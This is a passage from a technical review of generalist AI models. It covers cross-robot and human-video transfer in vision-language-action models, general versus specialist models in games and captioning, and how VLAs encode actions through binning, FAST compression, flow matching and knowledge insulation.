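Language models have mostly improved as developers added more text, and many roboticists expected pooled robot data to work the same way. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* by pretraining four models on progressively larger datasets. The first used selected public datasets from Open X-Embodiment, the second added recordings from additional real robots, the third added simulated data, and the fourth added data from robots controlled by joint angles. They then fine-tuned all four models in the same way.

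On RoboCasa, a set of 24 simulated kitchen tasks, the model without robot pretraining succeeded 45.1% of the time. Pretraining on the public data raised this to 54.7%. Adding data from the other real robots lowered it to 48.8%, and the two larger mixtures reached 49.6% and 50.0%. LIBERO, another simulated benchmark, showed the same pattern with smaller differences. On both benchmarks, every mixture beat no robot pretraining, but the smallest mixture did best. On a real arm, every pretrained model also beat the one without pretraining, and adding simulated data lowered performance on several tasks.

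Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to "destructive interference" between dissimilar datasets, but dilution could also explain it. Their main training stage takes 200,000 steps of 256 examples, or about 51 million examples, while the full mixture contains about 180 million even after they thinned out the largest sources. If they trained every mixture for the same number of steps, each added dataset reduced training on the public data, which may have been the most relevant. A longer run on the largest mixture would help separate the two explanations.

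Ye, Gao and colleagues (2026) reported a more negative result for the same public collection in *StarVLA-α*. Their model adds a very simple action output to a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model. They gave it different kinds of extra robot pretraining, then fine-tuned it on either a simulated two-armed robot (the RoboTwin benchmark) or a simulated humanoid (RoboCasa-GR1). The table shows success rates in per cent with the smallest and largest amounts of fine-tuning data.

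| Extra pretraining | Two arms, little data | Two arms, much data | Humanoid, little data | Humanoid, much data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 88.2 | 9.8 | 53.8 |
| Open X-Embodiment | 30.2 | 83.6 | 1.2 | 27.8 |
| InternData-A1, which includes similar two-armed robots | 63.6 | 88.6 | 2.8 | 35.4 |
| Varied versions of the two-armed tasks | 79.7 | 88.8 | 2.2 | 33.3 |

For the two-armed robot, closely related pretraining helped enormously when data were scarce but made almost no difference when they were plentiful. Pretraining on Open X-Embodiment lowered performance by 20 points with little data and by about 5 with much more. For the humanoid, all three kinds of pretraining lowered performance, even with 1,000 demonstrations per task.

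Wang and colleagues found that public data from the same collection helped, but this conflicts less with Ye and colleagues' result than it seems to. Most of the collection shows single arms with simple grippers, as do the benchmarks on which the data helped. Ye and colleagues tested it on robots with two arms or a humanoid body. The two groups also selected the data and represented the actions differently, so similarity between robots may not fully explain why their results differ.

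### One joint model against separate ones

The most direct test of joint training is to train the same network once on all the tasks together and once on each group of tasks separately. Ye and colleagues did this with four simulated benchmarks that span five kinds of robot. They did not tune the joint model further for any benchmark.

| Benchmark | Separate models | One joint model |
|---|---|---|
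| LIBERO, average of four sets | 97.9% | 97.8% |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX arm | 64.6% | 65.2% |
| SimplerEnv, Google robot, varied scenes | 70.2% | 69.8% |
| SimplerEnv, Google robot, matched scenes | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| RoboTwin, clean scenes | 88.2% | 88.7% |
| RoboTwin, randomised scenes | 88.3% | 87.8% |
| RoboCasa-GR1, humanoid | 53.8% | 57.3% |

(The LIBERO figure for the separate models is the average of the four scores that Ye and colleagues report, although they print it as 98.8%.)

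The two columns are nearly equal except on the humanoid, where the joint model gains 3.5 points. Even that gain may not come from sharing, because Ye and colleagues did not match the models' computing budgets, and they found that larger training batches improved the joint model. The safest conclusion is that merging the models lowered scores very little, if at all. That is a good result for someone who wants to replace several models with one, though it is weaker than the positive transfer that the third condition requires. Each separate model also covers a whole benchmark, so it is at most a specialist in a family of tasks.

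Pretraining on the two-armed tasks and then fine-tuning on the humanoid cut humanoid success from 53.8% to 33.3%, yet training on both at once, along with the other benchmarks, did no harm. A likely reason is that pretraining on one robot shifts the network away from the general features of the original vision-language model before it sees any humanoid data, while joint training includes the humanoid from the start. If so, some reported negative transfer comes from the order of training and is weak evidence about whether one network can learn both skills.

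### Learning from human hands

People are an extreme case of a different embodiment, but video of human hands is much cheaper to collect than robot demonstrations. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested whether a robot could learn from such video. They used π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, and recorded 14 hours of people wearing head and wrist cameras while doing four tasks. They tracked the hands in three dimensions with software and trained the model as if each hand were another robot's gripper.

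Each test involved something that only the human recordings contained. For example, the robot data showed a robot packing eggs into cartons, while the human recordings showed people sorting them by colour. Adding the human data raised sorting accuracy from 57% to 78%. It also raised the success rate for tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar kitchen from 32% to 71%, the success rate for tidying a dresser from 25% to 50%, and the score for clearing a table of new objects from 53% to 63%.

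Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiment from starting points with less varied robot pretraining. The human data did not help when there was no robot pretraining, or when it covered only a quarter of the full variety of scenes and tasks. On the dresser task, the human data did not help at up to half the full variety, and may have hurt. Gains were clear at three quarters and above, and larger when pretraining included other types of robot. Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025), the company's own account of the work, adds that egg sorting stopped improving after about 60% of the pretraining data without human video, but kept improving with it.

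The network's activity for human and robot examples formed separate clusters after little pretraining but overlapping clusters after a lot. This fits the idea that a network trained on varied robot data learns features that don't depend on a particular body, although the overlap may accompany the transfer without causing it. The experiment covered four tasks and six levels of pretraining, too few to show whether transfer rises gradually or has a sharp threshold.

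Much larger amounts of human video have had a smaller effect. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) held robot data fixed and increased the human video used in pretraining from 1% to 100% of a collection of about 1,850 hours. The VLA's success rate on a simulated humanoid, measured after fine-tuning, rose from 38.3% to 43.8%. That difference is 13 successes in 240 attempts and could be due to chance, although a second type of model improved by a similar amount.

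Their measurements of prediction error are more informative. On recordings from a real robot, the VLA's error in predicting where the wrist would move fell by 20%, but its errors in wrist rotation and finger position showed no consistent improvement. A robot seems to learn much more from human video about where to put its hand than about how to use its fingers. The π0.5 experiment also relied on robot data for gripper control, since it took no gripper commands from the human recordings.

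### When transfer is positive

Similarity between tasks is the best predictor of transfer in these experiments, and it depends on the robot's body and the format of its actions as well as on what the task looks like. O'Neill and colleagues did not align their robots' coordinate systems, so the same output could produce very different motions on two arms. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of this choice. Pretraining lowered the average LIBERO score from 84.4% to 83.5% when they expressed movements in the fixed coordinates of the robot's surroundings, but raised it from 81.9% to 84.5% when they expressed movements relative to the gripper. These differences are small, and the two formats did about equally well on a real arm, but some of the dissimilarity between robots evidently comes from engineering choices such as the coordinate system.

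How much a task gains from joint training depends mainly on how much data it already has. In Open X-Embodiment, pooling helped the robots with small datasets, and RoboCat's advantage over single-task networks was greatest where real data were limited. With plenty of data, a joint model usually does about as well as a separate one. More target data can also reduce the harm from unrelated pretraining, but the humanoid results show that it doesn't always.

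A network also has to be large enough to benefit. In Ye and colleagues' joint training, going from 2 to 4 billion parameters added 18.1 points on the WidowX arm and 6.6 on the humanoid, but going from 4 to 8 billion added less than one point. The size needed probably depends on the mix of tasks, since 4 billion parameters were enough for four benchmarks but might not be for Gato's 604 tasks.

Generalist robot models therefore partly meet the third condition. They have an advantage on jobs that resemble their training data but have few demonstrations of their own, which is probably most jobs, given the shortage of robot data. There is little evidence that training on games or conversation improves manipulation, so the case for combining robot skills in one model is much stronger than for combining everything Gato did.

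## Have general models overtaken specialists at games, captioning and chat?

Gato chatted poorly even by 2022 standards, but general models have since replaced specialists in both captioning and chat. Results in games are more mixed. Specialists remain far stronger at chess, for example, while general models are better at picking up a game they have never played, especially if the game pauses until they respond.

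### Captioning and chat

The best current evidence on captioning comes from *MONET* (2026), which introduces an open dataset of captioned images. People compared pairs of captions for 5,000 images. Two general models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and InternVL3-8B, ranked above both Florence-2-Large and the images' original captions. Florence-2-Large is a small vision model that also does object detection and similar jobs, but it is much closer to a pure captioner than Gemini is.

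Automatic scores can make specialist captioners look better than they are. *MM-SeR* (2025), which compares small captioning models with general ones, found that BERTScore, a common measure, penalises long captions. Longer captions also tended to contain more invented details, so the penalty is partly fair. A small captioner may still be the better choice for a device with little memory.

The case is easier to make for chat, because the leading chatbots are general models that also answer questions about pictures and write software. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey by Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), gives GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 as examples of general models that play unfamiliar games and help to build new ones. An Anthropic engineer reports that Fable 5.2 produced the first version of a shooting game from one prompt in about eight hours.

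Chess is a measured exception, even for systems that work in words. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) presents Queen, a language model trained for exactly that. It outrated OpenAI's Sol by more than 600 Elo points and Google's Gemini by more than 450, although both used high reasoning effort. On the Elo scale, a player who is d points stronger should on average take this share of the points:

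share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 600 points therefore means about 97%.

### Playing one game as well as possible

Queen is still weaker than Leela, a dedicated chess engine that learned by playing against itself. Leela follows the approach of DeepMind's AlphaZero, in which a network suggests promising moves, a search looks ahead through them, and the game results train the network further. DeepMind's later MuZero did not need the rules for its search, because it learned to predict the consequences of its moves. MuZero's method worked for chess, Go, shogi and 57 Atari games, but each game had its own trained network.

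AlphaStar, also from DeepMind, learned the strategy game StarCraft II by imitating human players and then competing against a league of its own variants. It reached grandmaster level in 2019 but could not play anything else. Luo and colleagues distinguish reusing a learning method from reusing trained weights, and these systems mostly reused the method. They fit Drexler's point that a general learning method can produce a narrow product.

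Specialist chess engines are still improving. *Chessformer* (2026) replaced the network in Leela with a transformer of about the same size and gained over 100 Elo points, more than twice what its rival Stockfish had gained in 14 months of development. Leela then beat Stockfish in several online tournaments. In April 2026, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reported that no known language model had reached competition level by reasoning in words. Queen has since narrowed the gap, but it did so through chess training.

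### Learning from recorded play

A generalist can avoid playing millions of practice games by imitating recorded play, as Gato and Multi-Game Decision Transformers did. Their Atari recordings came from RL agents, whereas *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) used videos that people had posted online. Most gameplay videos don't show which buttons the player pressed, but some include a picture of the gamepad that lights up with each press. A network trained to read these pictures identified buttons with 96% accuracy, and was used to label 40,000 hours of play from more than 1,000 games.

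NitroGen has about 500 million parameters. It takes a single frame and produces the next 16 gamepad actions by refining random noise in 16 steps. Without fine-tuning, it completes some tasks in a range of action games. To test transfer, Magne and colleagues left one game out of pretraining, fine-tuned the model on it, and compared the result with the same network trained from scratch on the same data.

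Pretraining raised the task-completion rate by 10% on average in a game viewed from above and by 25% in a 3D role-playing game. These are relative gains, so a 25% improvement would raise a success rate from 40% to 50%. With 30 hours of data from the 3D game, the gain was 52% for combat, 25% for navigation and only 5% for tasks built on that game's own mechanics. The network seems to have learned behaviour common to many action games.

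The comparison does not include a human player or a specialist trained with RL, so it cannot show parity with either. NitroGen also takes no instructions and cannot plan far ahead, and the game pauses while the model computes.

### Starting from a vision-language model

The alternative is to start from a model that already handles pictures and text and train it to act. DeepMind's SIMA, from 2024, followed short instructions in 3D games through the screen, keyboard and mouse, but could not reply. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes its successor, a Gemini Flash-Lite model fine-tuned on ten virtual worlds, including the commercial games No Man's Sky and Valheim. Most of the game data are recordings of people playing. The model then trains with RL on tasks whose results can be checked. It writes its key presses as text, alongside its replies.

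SIMA 2 succeeds about twice as often as SIMA in its training worlds and comes close to people with experience of the games. Those people had the same time limits as the agent, some as short as three seconds, and did better when the limits were removed. SIMA 2 is still weak at combat. Its game training was essential, since without it the Flash-Lite model it was built on succeeded only 3.2% of the time and the larger Gemini Pro 7.0%.

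DeepMind kept the Viking survival game ASKA and a set of Minecraft tasks out of training. SIMA 2 beat SIMA by more than 10 percentage points on each and succeeded at 26 of the 50 kinds of Minecraft task. People new to these games succeeded on their first attempts about 32% of the time in ASKA and 19% in Minecraft, and DeepMind says SIMA 2 is approaching that level. But people learn the basics of a game within two or three tasks. SIMA 2 can also improve, by training further on its own attempts, which another Gemini model judges. This raised its scores in ASKA without new human demonstrations.

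SIMA 2 is also the closest successor to Gato in combining talking and acting, but the combination weakened other abilities. After training, the model scored 8.4% lower than the original on a coding test, 15.4% lower on mathematics and 19.5% lower on science, in relative terms. *SIMA 2* calls these losses modest, but the drop in science is large. Such losses may be avoidable. *Odysseus* (2026) reports that a vision-language model trained by RL on Super Mario Land kept its general abilities and improved by 23.1% (again relative) on Super Mario Bros., which it had not seen in training.

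ByteDance's *Game-TARS* (2025) trained on far more games, over 500, along with captions, questions about images and recordings of other computer work, totalling more than 500 billion tokens. Some players spoke their thoughts aloud while recording, so the model could learn when to reason as well as which keys to press. In Minecraft, it succeeded at 72% of exploration and object tasks, 55% of menu tasks and 66% of combat tasks. OpenHA, an earlier Minecraft specialist, succeeded at 30 to 33% of the tasks in each group.

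Game-TARS had also trained on a lot of Minecraft, so this comparison tests whether it can match a specialist at a familiar game. The specialist was a research model with much less training, which makes it a modest baseline. The transfer results are more interesting: adding 200 billion tokens from other games raised Minecraft success from 42% to 65%, and adding the non-game data raised it to 72%. More data also meant more training, so the variety of data may not explain the whole gain, but these results show no sign of the harm that wider data did to some robot models.

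Game-TARS beat new human players in two of four unseen browser games and came close to them in the other two. The comparison used the model's best score from at least five attempts and the best score from at least four people, which is weaker evidence of reliability than an average. The games also paused for the model.

### Hours of play, and a second game

ByteDance trained Lumine on one game, Genshin Impact, but the agent later played others too. *Lumine* (2025) started with a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model and trained it on 1,731 hours of human play, 200 hours of play with instructions and 15 hours with written reasoning. Each second, the agent receives five frames and outputs 30 keyboard and mouse actions, without pausing the game. The table compares its completion times with those of human players.

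| Game and mission | Lumine | New players | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genshin Impact, Act I | 56 minutes | 78 minutes | 53 minutes |
| Genshin Impact, Acts II and III | 4.7 hours | – | 3.6 hours |
| Wuthering Waves, first two missions (unseen) | 107 minutes | 101 minutes | – |
| Honkai: Star Rail, first chapter (unseen) | 7 hours | 4.7 hours | – |

Lumine finished these missions without fine-tuning for the two unseen games, which is strong evidence of transfer. But Wuthering Waves has much the same controls and combat as Genshin Impact, and Honkai: Star Rail shares some of its controls and menus. Lumine repeatedly tried to jump across gaps in Honkai, where characters cannot jump. It could not complete longer tasks in the more realistic and punishing Black Myth: Wukong.

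Playing for hours requires abilities that a ten-second task does not test. In a test that split Act I into five parts and ran each three times, Lumine completed 14 of the 15 attempts with written reasoning but only 10 without it. The failures without reasoning often happened because Lumine left the mission for a puzzle or an enemy. It keeps at most 20 frames, or four seconds of play, plus its earlier reasoning. In one new region, it accidentally switched off the marker for its current quest, wrongly concluded that it had switched the marker back on, and wandered for about two hours.

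A controlled study that Luo and colleagues describe may explain why success depends so much on similarity. Across 120 training runs, models first learned control skills that helped in many games. With further training, they learned about particular worlds, which helped only in those worlds and related ones.

More variety should then help, and two recent projects produce it automatically. *Player-1* (2026) adds reinforcement learning in 16 synthetic environments to training on recorded play. According to Luo and colleagues, its 9-billion-parameter model succeeds at 38.3% of a set of Minecraft tasks, against 12.6% for the best alternative tested. *Game2Player* (2026) uses a coding agent to turn 568 web games into training environments. Training on 307 hours of play from these environments raised the average progress of another 9-billion-parameter model on *GameWorld* (2026) from 30.0% to 53.1%.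 *GameWorld* is a separate benchmark of 34 games that pauses while the model responds.

### Unfamiliar games without instructions

The largest frontier models can now learn some new games without the tester fine-tuning them on those games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of abstract, turn-based games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July 2026. By November, GPT-6.2 had scored 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%.

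The software around a model affects these scores a lot. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 99.9% when the software preserved its hidden reasoning between requests, but 62.7% when Astra could carry forward only notes it had written. With the hidden reasoning preserved, Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This is the best result here on new games, but the games have fixed rules and clear goals, and nothing changes until the player acts.

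General models can also sustain much longer projects. Luo and colleagues report that four Gemini 4 Argon agents defeated the Ender Dragon, Minecraft's final boss, in about 27 hours. This was a single run on the Easy setting, from a random starting world. The agents wrote 2,783 programs that controlled their characters through a software library, so the run did not test whether they could play with a keyboard and mouse.

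### When the game doesn't wait

Many of the scores above come from games that pause while the model chooses an action, and removing the pause can reverse a ranking. On four benchmarks that Luo and colleagues cite, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 52.1 with pauses and 17.6 without. Gamer, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on recorded play, dropped only from 33.9 to 29.5.

Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, found the same reversal with newer models. They compared GPT-6.1 Sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, a model that picks from a list of actions in about half a second. Both received the state of the game as text. Sol did better in five of six types of game when the games had pauses, but when they had none, Sol averaged 1.51 out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. In one Snake game, turning left was safe when the model received the board, but the model took 824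 milliseconds to respond and the snake moved every 667 milliseconds, so the turn came too late and killed the snake.

No model in that comparison averaged above 16.62, so speed alone doesn't make a good player. A specialist can be both fast and skilled. *Faynt* (2026) presents policies for the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee. The game runs at 60 frames a second, or 16.7 milliseconds per frame, and the optimised policies respond within 12.1 milliseconds 99% of the time.

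Reasoning less often can speed up a general model. *Game-TARS* scored 13.2 in the shooter Doom without written reasoning and 7.2 with reasoning at every step, partly because reasoning sometimes led the model to the false conclusion that it had already finished. In the number puzzle 2048, reasoning at every step raised the score from 445 to 986. Reasoning only at selected moments gave 11.5 in Doom and 924 in 2048, close to the better result in each game.

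Another remedy is for the slow model to delegate the fast work. GPT-6.1 Sol takes a median of 6.1 seconds per call even at low effort, so *AutoPILOT* (2026) lets it start small controllers that keep playing in the background. Pan and colleagues had Sol study Jev's failures between games and write instructions for Jev, which raised Jev's average from 13.51 to 24.19 after two rounds. Both arrangements resemble Drexler's development services, although here the product can be as small as a page of instructions.

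## How does a vision-language model become a robot controller?

A vision-language model can play a game by writing the names of keys, as SIMA 2 does, but a robot arm's motors need exact numbers many times a second. To build a vision-language-action model (VLA), developers start with a vision-language model already trained on web pictures and text. They then train it on recordings of robots carrying out written instructions, and choose a format for its movement outputs. This format affects how precisely the robot moves and how much of its original knowledge the model retains.

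### The starting model and the recordings

*OpenVLA* (2024) describes an open VLA with 7 billion parameters, built from the vision-language model Prismatic-7B. In Prismatic, two vision encoders turn each patch of a camera image into vectors, one capturing mostly spatial detail and the other mostly what the objects are. A small network called a projector converts these vectors into the form that the language model, Llama 2, uses for words. Prismatic could answer questions about a photograph but had not been trained to produce robot movements.

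The developers then trained OpenVLA on 970,000 recorded attempts from Open X-Embodiment, keeping only those from single-arm robots with at least one external camera. The model receives an image and an instruction and predicts the recorded command as a string of action tokens, which are the only tokens counted in the loss. Language models usually go through their training data once or twice, but OpenVLA went through its data 27 times because its performance on real robots kept improving until it predicted more than 95% of the action tokens correctly. The developers also had to train the vision encoders, although freezing them usually works better for vision-language models. They suspect that the pretrained encoders miss some of the fine spatial detail a robot needs.

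OpenVLA's success rate across 29 tasks was 16.5 percentage points higher than RT-2-X's, although RT-2-X is nearly eight times as large. Most later VLAs are smaller than OpenVLA, and *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) puts the usual size of their vision-language models at 2 to 4 billion parameters.

### Binned action tokens

OpenVLA's command has seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. Like Gato and RT-2, it turns each number into a token by binning, here with 256 equal bins:

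bin = 256 · (x − low) / (high − low), rounded down

Here low and high are the 1st and 99th percentiles of that number in the training data. Llama 2's tokeniser has room for only 100 new tokens, so the developers overwrote its 256 least-used tokens.

The table shows one command converted to bins and back, assuming ranges of −30 to 30 mm for position, −9 to 9 degrees for rotation and 0 to 1 for the gripper. Each bin is decoded to its midpoint.

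| Number | Command | Bin | Decoded | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 12.4 mm | 180 | 12.305 mm | 0.095 mm |
| Sideways | −4.0 mm | 110 | −4.102 mm | 0.102 mm |
| Up | −21.7 mm | 35 | −21.680 mm | 0.020 mm |
| Roll | 0.6° | 136 | 0.598° | 0.002° |
| Pitch | −3.0° | 85 | −2.988° | 0.012° |
| Yaw | 7.0° | 227 | 6.996° | 0.004° |
| Gripper | 1 (open) | 255 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

For a command within the range, the error is at most half a bin, or 1/512 of the range. That is about 0.12 mm or 0.035 degrees here, which is too small to matter for most household tasks, and the robot can correct it after the next camera image.

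RT-2 set its ranges by the smallest and largest recorded values, which makes them sensitive to outliers. In this example, one faulty recording of a 300 mm jump forward would widen the range from 60 mm to 330 mm and make its bins 5.5 times as wide. OpenVLA avoids this by using percentiles, but it cannot output anything beyond them. With the ranges above, it would output a 40 mm movement as 29.9 mm.

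### FAST: compressing the movement first

Binning works much less well for robots that need many commands a second. *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a two-armed shirt-folding robot that needs 14 numbers 50 times a second, or 700 tokens for each second of movement. Each command is almost the same as the one before, so a network can get a low loss by copying the previous values without learning much about folding.

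They demonstrated the problem by training a small transformer to draw a smooth curve through four points. It did well with 25 steps per curve. As they increased the number of steps towards 800, without making the curves more complicated, the error rose steeply until the network just repeated its first value. On real robots, policies with binned tokens made no progress at folding shirts, or at clearing a table at 20 commands a second.

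FAST compresses a whole action chunk before turning it into tokens. It uses the discrete cosine transform, also used in JPEG compression, to rewrite a series of values as a sum of cosine waves. The slow waves capture the overall shape of the movement, and the fast waves capture sudden changes. Most robot movements are smooth, so most of the fast waves have weights close to zero.

Suppose one joint's next four commands are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, on a scale where −1 to 1 covers nearly all the training data. In its standard form, the transform turns these into the weights 0.50, −0.22, 0.00 and −0.02, from the slowest wave to the fastest. FAST multiplies the weights by 10 and rounds them to get 5, −2, 0 and 0. Reversing the process gives 0.12, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.38, so the compression loses a little accuracy.

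FAST then lists the rounded weights for all the joints, with the slowest waves first. It shortens the list with byte-pair encoding, a method from language models that replaces common combinations with single tokens. One second of shirt folding needs 53 tokens instead of 700. At 5 commands a second there is less repetition to remove, so the count for a single arm drops only from 35 to 20.

With FAST, the same kind of network learned both tasks that binning had failed on. Another version, trained on about 10,000 hours of robot data, matched Physical Intelligence's π0 model with a fifth as much training computation. But it still had to produce its tokens one at a time, and took about 750 milliseconds to generate one second of movement, compared with 100 milliseconds for π0.

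### Flow matching in an action expert

π0 avoids action tokens by adding a second network that outputs ordinary decimal numbers. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, started from PaliGemma, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, and attached an action expert with 300 million. The original model, or backbone, processes the images and instruction once. The action expert reads the backbone's internal results through the transformer's attention layers and produces a chunk of 50 actions.

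It does this by flow matching, a relative of the diffusion methods that generate images. The expert starts with random numbers in place of the 50 actions and adjusts them all together, in ten small steps, until they form a movement. For training, the developers take a recorded chunk A and random noise ε of the same size, and mix them:

A(τ) = τ·A + (1 − τ)·ε

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the recorded movement. The straight path from one to the other has the constant velocity A − ε, which the expert v learns to predict from the mixture, the value of τ and the observation o:

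Loss = average of ‖ v(A(τ), τ, o) − (A − ε) ‖²

The average runs over recorded chunks, random noise and values of τ. At run time, each of the ten steps adds a tenth of the predicted velocity to the current numbers. (Black and colleagues print the target as ε − A, which would lead away from the recorded movement under their own update rule. Fan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Actions*, use the same method and give the sign shown here.)

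This procedure can handle tasks with several good solutions. Suppose a cup stands in the robot's way, and half the demonstrations pass it on the left (−1) and half on the right (+1). A network trained to make a single prediction that minimises squared error will output the average, 0, and the robot will hit the cup.

Flow matching also uses squared error, so the first step points towards the middle. In later steps, though, the expert receives a partly formed movement. If that movement leans to the right, it probably came from a demonstration that went right, so the predicted velocity turns that way. With perfectly learned velocities, a random start of 0.5 drifts down to 0.35 in the first four steps, then turns and reaches 1.0 on the tenth, while a start of −0.5 ends at −1.0. The random start determines the route, and the actions in the chunk tend to follow the same route because the expert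 adjusts them together.

Binned tokens can also represent both routes, since the network gives each bin its own probability. Averaging is often less harmful than the cup example suggests. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) replaces OpenVLA's action tokens with a small output network that predicts decimal numbers directly. According to scores listed in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025), this version averages 97.1% on the four main LIBERO sets, against 94.2% for π0. In that paper's own tests on clearing a real table, though, direct prediction had the lowest overall performance of the methods compared.

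Black and colleagues also trained OpenVLA on their own robot data. Without fine-tuning for each task, π0 did far better on five tasks, even when trained for no more steps than OpenVLA. It isn't clear how much of this is due to flow matching, because π0 also produces actions in chunks, while OpenVLA produces them one at a time. The FAST version of π0 produces chunks of actions as tokens and performs about as well as the original, so chunking probably explains much of the difference.

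Most chunk-based models, like Gato's real-robot setup, have little or no memory. Hu, Zaech and colleagues (2026) point out in *AR-VLA* that such a model starts afresh at every new observation and must infer again how fast the arm is moving and what it has already done. Their action expert keeps a running record of its own movements, which gave smoother motion and success rates at least as high as those of existing methods.

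The action expert makes it harder to call π0 a single network, but π0 is still not a set of specialists, because the same expert serves every task and every robot in the training data. Each command has 18 numbers, and π0 sets the unused ones to zero for robots with fewer joints. This is compatible with the fifth condition, one system at run time, at least for the part that produces movement.

### Protecting the language model

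The action expert is an untrained network attached to a trained backbone. Its weights are random at the start of training, and its gradients flow back through the attention layers and change backbone weights that were already useful. Driess and colleagues found that this slowed training and made the robot worse at following instructions. In one test, they told a π0 robot to put a spoon in a bin, and it picked up a piece of rubbish instead.

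Freezing the backbone would prevent the damage, but its original features were not good enough for control. With a frozen backbone, the robot scored 0% at folding shirts.

Driess and colleagues therefore proposed knowledge insulation. The action expert uses the backbone's output, but training blocks the expert's gradients from reaching the backbone, so errors in the decimal actions change only the expert's weights. The backbone learns about movement by predicting the same actions in the form of FAST tokens. It also trains on captions, questions about images and written plans for robots. The FAST tokens and the decimal actions cannot attend to each other, so the expert cannot copy the answer from the tokens during training. At run time, the robot uses only the expert's actions, so it doesn't have to wait for the slower tokens.

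The insulated model learned to clear a table as fast as the FAST version of π0, while the original π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach similar performance. Each step takes about 20% more computation because the model learns both formats, but the total is still much lower.

Insulation mainly helps the model follow instructions and recognise unfamiliar objects, though stopping the gradients is only part of the reason. When training included image-and-text data, the model could follow instructions well even without stopping the gradients. These data were particularly important when the robot had to move objects it had not seen in training. Insulation also helps more in some settings than in others. On a set of tabletop tasks with a different arm, the insulated model scored 0.55 and π0 scored 0.49, each with an uncertainty of 0.09. Driess and colleagues say that instruction following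 is still far from perfect, probably because a robot can often guess the task from the scene in its training data and so learns to ignore the words.

### NEO-VLA's test of understanding data

Fan and colleagues tested the image-and-text data on their own model, NEO-VLA, which has a 2-billion-parameter backbone. Instead of a separate vision encoder, it uses a few small layers to turn each 32-by-32-pixel square into a vector, which the backbone processes together with the words. Like π0, NEO-VLA has a flow-matching action expert. The expert's gradients do change the backbone, so any protection for the backbone must come from the training data.

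One version trained on robot actions alone. The other also received questions about images, diagrams and charts on every second training step, at a tenth of the weight given to robot actions. Both versions trained in tidy scenes and were then tested on RoboTwin, the simulated two-armed robot, in scenes with random changes.

The version trained with understanding data succeeded 69.4% of the time, compared with 10.7% for the action-only version. The first also lost at most 1.5 points on each of five tests of image understanding, while the second could no longer produce valid text. This is a very large effect for data that contain no robot movements. It suggests that a generalist robot model can benefit from keeping its ability to answer questions, even if it is used only to control robots.

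The result comes from one model on one simulated benchmark. Fan and colleagues also don't give the action-only version's score in tidy scenes, so that version may have become worse at the tasks in general, not only at coping with changes. Still, the result agrees with what Driess and colleagues found on real robots.

NEO-VLA also showed that frozen features can sometimes be useful for control. It scored 90.9% on LIBERO with its backbone frozen after image-and-text training, so that only the action expert and its connections learned from robot data. Two ordinary vision-language models scored 79.5% and 84.5% under the same conditions. LIBERO is, however, much easier than folding a real shirt.

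Performance also depends on which layers the expert reads. With a frozen 40-layer backbone, an expert that read layers from across the full depth scored 90.9%, while one limited to the last 28 layers scored 86.7%. Early layers keep more detail about edges and positions, which later layers partly replace with information about what things are. This may be the same lack of spatial detail that OpenVLA's developers suspected in their vision encoders.

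### Starting from video instead

A vision-language model learns what things are called, mostly from still pictures and text. World-action models instead start from a model trained to generate video, which has had to learn how objects move. Developers then train that video model to predict robot actions along with future images. *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026), from the video-generation company Runway, gives the main commercial argument for this approach, which is that robot recordings are scarce and expensive while video is practically unlimited.

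Runway released the weights of its Praxis-1 model in November 2026. According to Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026), the model has 27 billion parameters, several times as many as most VLAs, and predicts video and actions together. It succeeded in 46.2% of 1,200 attempts on NVIDIA's RoboLab-120 benchmark, ahead of every other world-action model and every VLA with public weights. The next-highest score Runway lists is 42.9%, for FLUX 3 Action. Runway's partners have used Praxis-1 on a legged humanoid, an industrial arm and a two-armed warehouse robot, but Runway describes fine-tuning as the way to adapt it to a new body. This falls short of the second condition, which requires no tuning per task.

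A leaderboard cannot show whether video prediction caused the improvement, because the models also differ in size and data. In *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled study, keeping the underlying model fixed and training it either on actions alone, as in a standard VLA, or on actions together with other goals such as generating future video.

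Training on actions alone worked best on RoboCasa-GR1, which tests a simulated humanoid, under familiar conditions. On LIBERO-Plus, which varies conditions such as the lighting, the camera angle and the layout of the objects, adding video generation raised the success rate from 77.96% to 81.22%. Most of the improvement came from tests that changed the camera angle, where the success rate rose by 13.32 points. The success rate did not improve when the robot's starting position or the layout of the objects changed.

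Tang and colleagues also tested whether the robot uses the video of the future that the model generates. Policies that could read this video while choosing actions did about 15 points better under changed conditions than matched policies that could not, but 2 to 4 points worse under familiar ones. When the researchers altered the video while the robot was working, adding strong noise changed the predicted actions by less than 1%, but reversing the order of the two future frames lowered success under changed conditions by 24 to 32 points. The policy apparently depends much more on the order of events than on the exact appearance of the future.

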